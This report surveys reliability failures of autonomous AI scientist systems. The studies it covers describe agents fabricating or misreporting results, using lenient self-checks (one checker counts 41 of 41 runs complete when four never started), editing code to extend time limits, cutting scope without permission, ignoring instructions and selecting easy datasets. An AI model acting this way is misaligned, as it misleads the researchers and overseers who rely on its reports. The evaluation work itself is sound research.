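# Reliability failures of autonomous AI scientist systems

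## What is an autonomous AI scientist, and what can fail in it?

An autonomous AI scientist, or AI scientist system, is a large language model together with the software that lets it take a research project from a question to a written paper with little or no human help. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) defines a system as fully autonomous if the user has to supply only the final objective. Most of these systems do research on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an exception, a system that developed three cognitive science studies with human participants, although people still launched and monitored the experiment.

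Two of the best-known systems, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, have public code, so outsiders can study them. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist, and presented its first version (v1) in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) and its second (v2) in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025). Researchers at the chip maker AMD, Johns Hopkins University and ETH Zurich built Agent Laboratory, which they present in *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su et al., 2025) as an assistant for human researchers that can also run unattended. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the workflow that such systems share into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review.

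The *model* in such a system is the trained language model. It takes a text and produces a continuation, such as a paragraph, a piece of code or a decision about the next step, but it cannot run the code or open a file. The *scaffold*, which some papers call a harness, is the software around the model that does this. It includes prompts, instruction files, tools, memory, division into roles and checks. An *agent* is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the outcome to the text, and the model proposes the next action. One scaffold may use several models. In the version of The AI Scientist described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 generates the ideas and criticises the code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o inspects the figures.

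### One project, from idea to paper

In the project behind The AI Scientist's best-known success, Yamada and colleagues prompted v2 with the theme from a workshop's website, negative results and unexpected findings. The system generated about twenty research *ideas*, then about twenty more after they changed the prompt to favour real-world applications. During this stage it can query Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to see whether somebody has already done the work. The researchers then picked three ideas to pursue.

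One of the three concerned compositional generalization, a neural network's ability to handle new combinations of parts it already knows, such as an unfamiliar sum made of familiar numbers and operators. The *hypothesis* was that an extra penalty during training, called compositional regularization, would improve this ability. The penalty discourages large jumps between the network's internal representations of one symbol and the next. The next stage received a short structured record containing a title, the hypothesis and a list of experiments, which was the *plan*. The list started with two synthetic test sets (SCAN and COGS), followed by machine translation and semantic parsing on real datasets, then trials of different penalty strengths and a comparison with rival methods.

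In v1, people begin by supplying a template, which is a working program that trains a small model on a standard task. Each idea is a proposed change to that program. The model that proposes the ideas also scores them for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Yamada and colleagues dropped the templates because somebody had to write a new one for every topic.

*Code* and *experiment* form a single loop in v2. An experiment manager takes the project through four stages, which are building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or vary one component to see what it contributes. At each stage the system searches a tree in which every node holds a script, the plan behind it, and its results, error messages and figures. The model writes the script, a Python interpreter runs it, and a model that can read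 images checks the plots. If the script crashes or the plots have visible faults, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. It may refine nodes without such faults. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best node as the root of the next tree. A mistake in that node's script, for instance in how it builds the test data, can therefore affect everything that follows. The older v1 instead runs up to five experiments in sequence, with up to four attempts to repair each one. After every experiment, the agent writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal.

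For the *analysis*, v2 repeats the best experiments with different random seeds, computes means and standard deviations, and combines the results into figures. It then writes the *paper* from these stored results. In v1, the system wrote the paper from the journal notes and saved plots, but it relied on written descriptions of the plots because it could not view images.

The compositional regularization paper reported that the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes hindered training. The plan had included translation and parsing tasks, but the paper reported results only for synthetic arithmetic expressions.

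Agent Laboratory starts a stage later, because a human supplies the idea. A "PhD" agent collects literature and settles on a plan in conversation with a "postdoc" agent. Two "engineer" agents then write the code that prepares the data, and a module called mle-solver writes and runs the experiments. The PhD and postdoc agents next agree on an interpretation of the results, and the PhD and a "professor" agent turn it into a report. The writing stage therefore receives an interpretation along with the numbers. Schmidgall and colleagues say that the PhD and postdoc agents look for an interpretation "that could contribute to a compelling academic paper", which is a different standard from accuracy. In autonomous mode, each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. In co-pilot mode, a human reviews the work after every stage and can order a repeat.

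### Memory, records and graders

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at each step. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A research project easily exceeds it. In Agent Laboratory, the retrieved papers could reach the limit for some models, and so could the printed output of an experiment. The model cannot use anything outside the window unless the scaffold puts it back.

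One remedy is *compaction*, in which a shorter summary replaces the earlier parts of a long session so that work can continue. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study with runs that lasted months, the research log grew to hundreds of entries, more than the agent could effectively attend to. The fix was a compact overview that the agent wrote. Summaries lose information, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that compaction can drop the hedge from a hedged finding, which matters in science.

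The *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs in one run. A scaffold can keep it on disk after its contents have left the context window, so a person can later compare it with the finished paper.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades a submission. These systems use judges during the research as well as on the final paper. In mle-solver, a judge scores each experiment program from 0 to 1 for how closely the code and its output fit the plan, and the solver continues from the highest-scoring programs. A judge that scores too high or rewards the wrong things will therefore misdirect the research as well as misgrade it. The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for v1 predicted the real decisions on 500 conference papers about as well as human reviewers do (a balanced accuracy of 65% against 66%). But when Schmidgall and colleagues adapted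 it for Agent Laboratory's own papers, it gave them an average of 6.1 out of 10 where human reviewers gave 3.8, so its accuracy on papers by human authors evidently did not carry over to papers by this system.

### The workshop acceptance

Lu and colleagues gave the fullest account of The AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026. Its central claim rests on three AI-generated manuscripts that the team submitted to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The paper on compositional regularization scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach it. The team withdrew the successful paper as planned, and the organisers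 said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

No human edited the text, the code or the results, but humans picked three ideas out of roughly forty, ran the whole system several times on each idea, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Their criteria were a good fit with the workshop's topic, correct formatting, and code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The three submissions had therefore already passed a human check for faulty code, which these systems commonly produce. Lu and colleagues answer that the system would have produced the same papers without any filtering, though among many others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but it leaves open how many of the others were sound. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does so.

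Lu and colleagues list substantial limitations. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's bar. Common failures include naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental errors, a lack of methodological rigour, duplicated figures, and hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact), such as inaccurate citations. Lu and colleagues expect better models to help, since newer ones wrote papers that their automated reviewer rated higher, but they add that confident errors have proved hard to remove and could continue to prevent people from trusting the output.

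### Four kinds of reliability failure

A reliability failure is a mismatch between the report and the work, or between the work and the plan. Weak ideas and honest negative results are not reliability failures. The workshop paper contains all three. Its main finding was negative, and the paper reported that the hypothesis had failed. The reviewers' shared complaint, that the paper gave too little reason to expect the penalty to help, concerns the quality of the idea.

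When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, so the test in large part measured memorization. The overlap probably raised the scores both with and without the penalty and could have hidden a real difference between them, which leaves even the negative result in some doubt. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss. Another figure showed an attention-based model clearly beating the LSTM, an older type of sequence network, contrary to the paper's claim. The text was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty acted on. It acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each symbol, but one of the published reviews describes it as acting on the hidden state, the network's running memory. The finished paper doesn't show whether dropping the translation and parsing tasks from the plan was a sensible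 way to save effort or an unplanned retreat.

Failures can also appear somewhere other than where they began. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which draws on 800 research runs, therefore classifies each of its 45 failure patterns by both the stage at which it appears and its root cause. Four broader kinds of failure are enough to start with.

*Biased results* arise when choices or wording lean towards a favourable outcome. For example, v1 wrote a paper about models that learn to generate simple patterns of points in a plane. On one dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues checked the main results table against the experiment logs and found that the numbers matched exactly, so only the interpretation was wrong.

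*Disregarded instructions*, or ignored scaffolding, means that the agent ignores the plans, rules and files that its scaffold supplies. For example, experiments in v1 had a time limit. When an experiment ran over, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

*Lost memory* occurs when decisions and results from earlier in the project no longer guide the agent. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system that trained a network for 100 epochs (full passes through the training data) and found that it overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Agents in that system tried 100 epochs at least six times across several runs. The instruction file prohibited this, so it is also a case of disregarded instructions. The paper attributes the repeated attempts to the limited context window, the lack of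 any lasting memory of negative results between runs, and the agent's tendency to argue that the circumstances were different this time. It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it has lost a rule or overridden it.

*Unsupported numbers* are values in the paper that the experiments do not back up. If the agent never produced the number or never ran the experiment, the failure is *fabrication*, whether or not it was deliberate. If the number exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run, the failure is *misattribution*. Schmidgall and colleagues give an example of fabrication from a paper that Agent Laboratory, using GPT-4o, wrote about the noise sensitivity of two kinds of image-recognition network. The paper credited its results to a careful search for the best settings and listed a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 32 and 50 epochs of training,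 but no such search had taken place. The same passage gives the number of "reasoning steps" as 5 to 10, depending on the complexity of the query, although an image classifier takes no reasoning steps and receives no queries.

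## How do agents fare when given a whole research project?

The examples so far come mostly from papers that developers chose to showcase, so they illustrate what can go wrong but give little idea of how often. Three studies from 2026 gave agents whole research projects and reported the outcome of each project, including failures.

### Four projects with a minimal scaffold

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a machine learning paper with simple tools and as little scaffolding as possible. Six agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen mainly for its long context window. The first combined two published papers into a research idea. The others wrote testable hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the results, decided what to revise after a failure, and outlined the paper. These agents could only read,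 write and list files and search the web. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write and run the experiments and then expand the outline into a full text.

Trehan and Chopra started from more than 135 papers and narrowed the resulting ideas to four. They asked the underlying papers' authors for their opinions on most of these ideas. Three of the four projects failed.

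One failed project was about AI players that cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. It never produced a usable experiment because the agents could not set up the game software reliably and cut the design down to a bare prototype.

Another project was meant to improve planning in a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The coding agent replaced the proposed planning method with a simpler one when training ran too slowly. The test also had flaws unrelated to this change. It used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player has to avoid holes. Both the new method and the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, so the experiment could not show whether the new method was safer. It also used only one random seed.

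The third failed project proposed a different change to world models: training them to reproduce the features an image-recognition model extracts from a scene instead of the scene's pixels. The plan called for training on a fixed set of recorded data, but the baseline, a well-known system called Dreamer, has to learn by interacting with its environment. The coding agent also rewrote Dreamer from scratch and fed it zeros instead of rewards. The rewritten baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, so beating it would not have shown that the idea worked. The system's evaluation agent noticed this only after the experiments had run.

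The fourth project tested a detector for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The idea was that a jailbreak pulls a model in two directions, so its answers to the same prompt should vary widely in meaning. The detector missed between 85% and 98% of the jailbreaks. The revision agent then changed the project's aim from proposing the detector to explaining why it fails. The main explanation was that well-trained models refuse in almost the same words each time, and the detector treated this consistency as a sign that the prompt was harmless.

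The resulting paper went to Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions, and its code passed an audit. A human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses.

Trehan and Chopra sort what went wrong into six failure modes:

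- falling back on training-data defaults, such as outdated libraries;
- implementation drift, as in the planning project;
- loss of memory and context over long tasks;
- overexcitement, meaning claims of success despite obvious failure;
- too little domain knowledge;
- weak scientific taste, meaning poor judgement about experimental design.

The last two are harder to see in a finished paper than a wrong number. An agent that knew the field would not have planned to train Dreamer on fixed data, and one with better taste would have noticed that FrozenLake was too easy to show a difference between the two methods. The code eventually ran in both projects, and a careless reader could have mistaken the output for a valid result.

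People intervened more often than the word "autonomous" suggests. They chose the ideas, prompted the coding agent during the experiments, and ended most failed experiments instead of leaving that decision to the revision agent. In the jailbreak project, a person had to point out degenerate outputs and results that were not statistically significant. People and Claude Code then edited the paper in two rounds, toning down overoptimistic claims in the second. On the conference's disclosure form, Trehan and Chopra rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI work. That may be a fair measure of labour, but the human share included corrections that the paper's accuracy depended on.

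One success in four projects is also weak evidence of a general success rate. Trehan and Chopra picked the jailbreak project because it looked feasible, which they prioritized over novelty, and it mostly required data analysis, whereas the others required new network designs. They acknowledge that they observed the failure modes but did not count them. They also changed the system during the work without testing each change separately, so it is unclear which changes helped.

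### Two unpublished questions, and their authors as graders

A conference acceptance is a noisy measure of quality even for human work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

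Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, used what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first examined whether a language model's "personas" (its stable patterns of behaviour) break down into separate traits that researchers can control by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to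 design an alarm for this without access to the correct answers for the new data, and to explain why the alarm depends on how these particular models work.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 in model credit, a separate GPU budget, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it like a conference referee, and could use three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

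The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tabular models scored 1. The reviewers were confident in these scores (4 and 5 out of 5).

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and produced complete manuscripts. The scaffold bug was the only technical obstacle they failed to overcome. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

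The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable, and both reviewers recognised them as close to their own first approaches. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. In the persona project, the agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal from inside the model could do the job better than methods that ignore its inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alternative detector, which Nguyen judged a repetition of published methods. The detector's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (0.5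 is chance).

David Africa made similar complaints in a review of the persona paper. The agent had picked five traits without a principled reason, and its results did not extend to a larger set. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so part of the apparent control may have come from the measure itself.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agent's own reviewer had already raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, and it never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. But the important objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, responding with caveats and narrower claims. One of the outside tools was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents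 cited it in their final reports.

The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its general approach after the first day or so. They could have started over, because the scaffold let an agent start a subagent with an empty context and no knowledge of the failed attempts. The evaluation may have contributed to their persistence, since it required a paper and gave them no way to report that they had no answer.

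Both agents also left resources unused. The persona agent used just over a third of its credit for model calls and the other about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly. Both agents ignored some explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

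The two reviews may not be impartial. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the research questions in their own way. In a side comment that he says he would leave out of a real review, Africa writes that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". An outside reviewer would not have held that against the AI's paper. One member of the core team was also a co-author of the paper on tabular models. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, which may have affected both the study's design and its interpretation.

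Still, the main objections don't depend on who wrote the papers. Six failed attempts, for example, do not prove that something is impossible. The AI reviewers, which had not worked on the questions, made many of the same points, but there was no good paper to test them on, so they might reject everything. A blind reviewer might have given a 3 instead of a 2, but is unlikely to have accepted either paper.

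The bigger limitation is the sample of two, which is too small to estimate a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues also chose questions that require creativity, so agents might do better on more incremental ones. The study does describe in detail how two well-funded attempts failed in similar ways, and a rerun of one question with another model and scaffold had much the same result.

The papers were poor research by Kirgis and colleagues' account, but the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case.

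### Fifteen open problems

A larger study, *Into the Unknown*, found far more trouble with honesty. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. The resulting 15 open problems span quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields, and a researcher can pursue all of them on a computer. For some, the agent has to find a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory. In one, the agent has to work out which experiments would show where a theory of laser beams crossing in a plasma stops matching detailed simulations.

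For each problem, the scientist also specified what a successful paper had to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned these answers into a task description and two checklists, and the scientists made 112 corrections. The task description stated all the conditions, so the agents knew what the graders would look for.

Nine agents each attempted every problem, which gave 135 submissions. They ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Zhipu (the developer of GLM), in most cases inside the developer's own scaffold. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. Agents had eight high-end graphics processors for six of the problems and a 16-core server for the others. Because agents in early trials often stopped before they had finished, the scaffold restarted them up to five times and had them review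 their own work. Each submission consisted of a paper, its code and the run logs.

Lee and colleagues graded each submission on three conditions. *Integrity* means the work contains no fabrication and no claims that a reader cannot verify. *Completeness* means all the required files and parts are present. *Sufficiency* means the work reaches the standard the scientist set. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every item four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four grades were passes. The same model also powered the best-performing of the nine agents.

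No submission met all three conditions. Integrity alone ruled out 114 of the 135. Only one submission was complete, and none was sufficient. The integrity failures fall into seven categories, and a submission can belong to several:

| Integrity failure | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
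| Use of held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The last row covers the crudest form of fabrication, typing a result into the program instead of computing it, which was rare. More often, the paper didn't match what the code did or what was in the logs. Half of the submissions claimed work that was never done.

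To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces by hand. In 58, they saw *lenient self-verification*, where an agent takes a limited check as proof that it has met a much broader requirement. One agent, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but wrote a launch script that covered only one setting. It then built a completeness checker from the script's list of runs. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent relied on it in every later review.

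In 34 traces, agents showed *insufficient backtracking*, which means they recognised that they had missed a requirement and wrote down the shortfall instead of fixing it. For example, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that its method missed the data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, but it documented this and wrote the paper anyway. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same behaviour. An agent that openly reports a limitation is still reliable for the reader, but this one did not deliver the working method that the scientist had asked for. In 21 traces, agents reduced the project's scope without permission by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

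Giving agents more time does not seem to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs by the same agent and found almost no relation between duration and the share of items passed. This evidence is only observational, since harder problems may take longer, but it fits the guess by Kirgis and colleagues that extra weeks would not have saved their two papers.

### How much depends on the strict rule

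Under the headline rule, a submission meets a condition only if it passes every item on the list. This is harsh when lists are long, and the best agent's papers were far better than a score of zero suggests. That agent passed about 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. If a list had 20 items and a submission had a 98% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all 20 about two times in three. With an 84% chance per item, it would pass them all only about 3% of the time.

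Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule that requires only 90% of the items. Under this rule, the number of complete submissions rises from 1 to 15, and the number of sufficient ones from 0 to 12. The finding that no submission met the scientists' standard is therefore partly due to the strictness of the original rule. The most common shortcoming, in 128 submissions, was inadequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the evaluation runs or a training log for each random seed. Fewer submissions, 83, missed the scientific targets themselves.

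Success is still rare under the looser rule. At most eight of the 135 submissions (6%) could have reached 90% on all three conditions. This limit is the sum, across the nine agents, of the number of submissions that reached 90% on each agent's weakest condition, since no agent can have more fully successful submissions than that.

The integrity result hardly depends on the rule. With the 90% threshold, 31 submissions pass instead of 21, and 104 still fail. Six of the nine agents have no passing submission under either rule, and they passed only 54% to 67% of the integrity items, so their failures are much more than occasional slips. However, the integrity condition also covers claims that nobody can verify, so some of these failures may come from poor records rather than false statements.

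One of those six agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Kirgis and colleagues had found to be honest. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for results that an agent had hidden or distorted to support a more attractive conclusion. Lee and colleagues counted any conflict between paper, code and logs, regardless of its cause or whether it favored the paper's conclusion. An agent can fail the second test without any tendency to deceive, by describing the planned experiment instead of the one it ran, though the effect on a reader who wants to use the result is much the same.

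### Research with a mechanical score

Other studies from 2026 report clear successes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents had to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, while preserving most of the model's general ability. They proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether the behaviour became less frequent.

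The best methods substantially reduced all ten. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents ideas from experienced researchers at the start did not improve the results. In an earlier project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and the agents again did better than human researchers. Both projects come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result, but the tests on new benchmarks and larger models do guard against methods that merely exploit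 the original score.

These tasks differ from the earlier ones in what the agent has to decide. Chen and colleagues defined success in advance, and a program could measure it after each attempt. An agent that chose a bad method could see this from the score and try another. The persona agent instead had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them, and whether a weak result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small. Africa and Nguyen criticised those decisions.

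The two kinds of task also differ in how much depends on the agent's own account. In the work by Chen and colleagues, the agent produces a trained model, and anyone can rerun the benchmarks on it, so a false account of the work doesn't change the score. In *Into the Unknown*, the agent produces a paper, which is worthless if it misdescribes what the agent did. A mechanical score also makes it legitimate to try many methods and keep the best one, as long as the final test uses fresh data. Someone who runs an AI scientist many times and keeps the most convincing paper has no equivalent test.

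A version of the alignment study on Anthropic's research blog was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those for which good measurements already exist.

A numerical target does not guarantee success, though. Several problems in *Into the Unknown* have one, such as reaching a given accuracy with half the measurements, but no agent produced a fully valid submission for those either. Besides hitting the target, the agent had to reproduce a baseline, follow a fixed protocol, keep records and write a truthful paper.

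An experiment at ARIA, a British research funding agency, falls between the two kinds of task. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, placed a system called Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature. Albert had to design its own experiments, as in open-ended research, but the researchers knew the laws and could count how many it found. With GPT-5.5, Albert discovered all five laws of the chemistry world, but it found at most three in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, whether it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results are the best of three runs, so a typical run probably did somewhat worse.

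Rowstron and Chadha did not deduct points for false laws in that experiment. As they point out, a system that finds three laws and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and claims no more. An objective score can therefore miss unsupported claims entirely unless it is designed to detect them.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic about research without such a score. It argues that if developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make errors unlike those of human researchers, and because many agents share the same model, they may all make the same ones. The paper does not test this experimentally. The studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues cannot settle it, because they can only report the errors that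 somebody found. Finding them took either specialists who had spent months on the same question or a detailed checklist with full access to the code and logs, and an ordinary reviewer has neither.

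## In what ways are their results biased?

A bias favours some outcomes over others, unlike an ordinary error, which can go in any direction. An AI scientist system can introduce bias when it selects what to test and report, when it lets the model's prior knowledge override the data, or when it describes its results as better than they are. Each of these needs its own test because a system can have one without the others. For example, it can accurately report results that it selected unfairly.

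### Choosing datasets, metrics and results

Luo and colleagues ran controlled experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four practices that make a method seem better than it is: testing it on easy datasets, letting it see the test data in advance, reporting only the more flattering metric, and choosing between results by their test scores.

They invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning so that the models could not have met it in training. On a well-known dataset, a system might score well because the model remembers the answers, or might pick the dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy. Each example in the new task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the sequences into "accept" and "reject". To be accepted, a sequence must meet several conditions, such as "exactly three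 triangles", "the fourth symbol is red", "an even number of squares" or "the first triangle comes before the first diamond". The AI scientist had to develop a program that learns to sort new sequences from labelled examples.

To study how the systems choose datasets, Luo and colleagues built 20 versions of the task, each harder than the last because it had longer sequences, more kinds of symbol or a more complex rule. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. They also listed an invented "state of the art" score for each dataset, supposedly the best accuracy anyone had reached. These scores were higher for easier datasets and were the only clue to difficulty. The system had to choose 4 of the 20 datasets before it ran any experiments. Luo and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each system, then another 1,000 times without the scores.

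Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 80% of those without reference scores. The list was in random order, so this did not favour easy datasets. But it means the system had no scientific reason for its choice, and a user who happened to list the easy datasets first would get a flattering test.

The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the reference scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, the figure was 18%, close to the 20% that an even spread would give. The preference is too strong to be chance, but it is less clear that the system was seeking flattering results. It was instructed to explain how its chosen datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable selection. A high reference score is also harder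 to beat, so choosing an easy dataset makes it harder to claim an improvement. In addition, only 350 of the 1,000 research ideas included dataset names, although the instructions required them.

The test for leaked data relied on deliberate errors in the labels. If a researcher flips 20% of the test labels at random, the predictions of a program that has learned the rule perfectly will differ from every flipped label, so its accuracy will be about 80%. A much higher score suggests the program had access to the test labels. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the systems, sometimes only in the validation and test data and sometimes in the training data too. They ran each system 20 times.

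Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling only once, with 71%. The AI Scientist v2 reached 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth. Luo and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the systems had used different data rather than peeking at the test data. Agent Laboratory had run its test on part of the dataset in one run and generated its own dataset in another, according to its log to speed up training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 had used samples of the data or generated new data in five runs. Generated data would not contain the flipped labels, which would explain how a perfect score was possible.

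Using a small sample or artificial data is a normal way to try out a program, but Agent Laboratory didn't disclose it in either of its two papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't in its papers either. A reader would take the reported accuracy as a result on the full benchmark.

The finding that neither system peeked is also limited, because the test catches only leaks large enough to push a score above the ceiling. A system that tried several settings and kept the one with the best test score would gain an unfair advantage, but its score would usually stay below the ceiling. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored under 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so those programs had hardly learned anything and their scores provide little evidence about leakage.

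#### Which metric to report

For the third experiment, Luo and colleagues needed two equally reasonable metrics that could give different results. *Shape-weighted accuracy* is the total weight of the correctly sorted sequences divided by the total weight of all sequences, where a sequence's weight is the number of different shapes in it, from one to four. *Colour-weighted accuracy* uses the number of different colours instead. Luo and colleagues could lower the shape-weighted score more than the colour-weighted one by putting wrong labels on 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes. Wrong labels on the sequences with the most colours had the opposite effect. A simple program that they built as a check had a shape-weighted accuracy of 68% and a colour-weighted accuracy of 71% when the wrong labels were on sequences with all four shapes, and 67% and 62% when they were on sequences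 with the most colours.

Agent Laboratory chose which metrics to report based on the order in which the instructions mentioned them, not on which gave the higher score. A system that picked the higher score should have switched metrics as the errors moved from shapes to colours. When the instructions mentioned shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower score. When they mentioned colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, which was the higher score, but three runs are too few to tell whether it selected the metric for its score or by chance.

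The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither, substituting F1 (another common measure of accuracy), the training loss or a metric of its own. This may be partly because the instructions specified "metrics like" the two. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system misused metrics deliberately, but an arbitrary choice of metric can still mislead a reader who assumes there was a reason for it.

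#### Selecting results by their test scores

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. A program learns from the training set, the researchers compare different versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set once, at the end. If they compare versions on the test set instead, part of the best version's lead will be due to luck. Choosing which results to report after seeing their test scores is called *post-hoc selection*.

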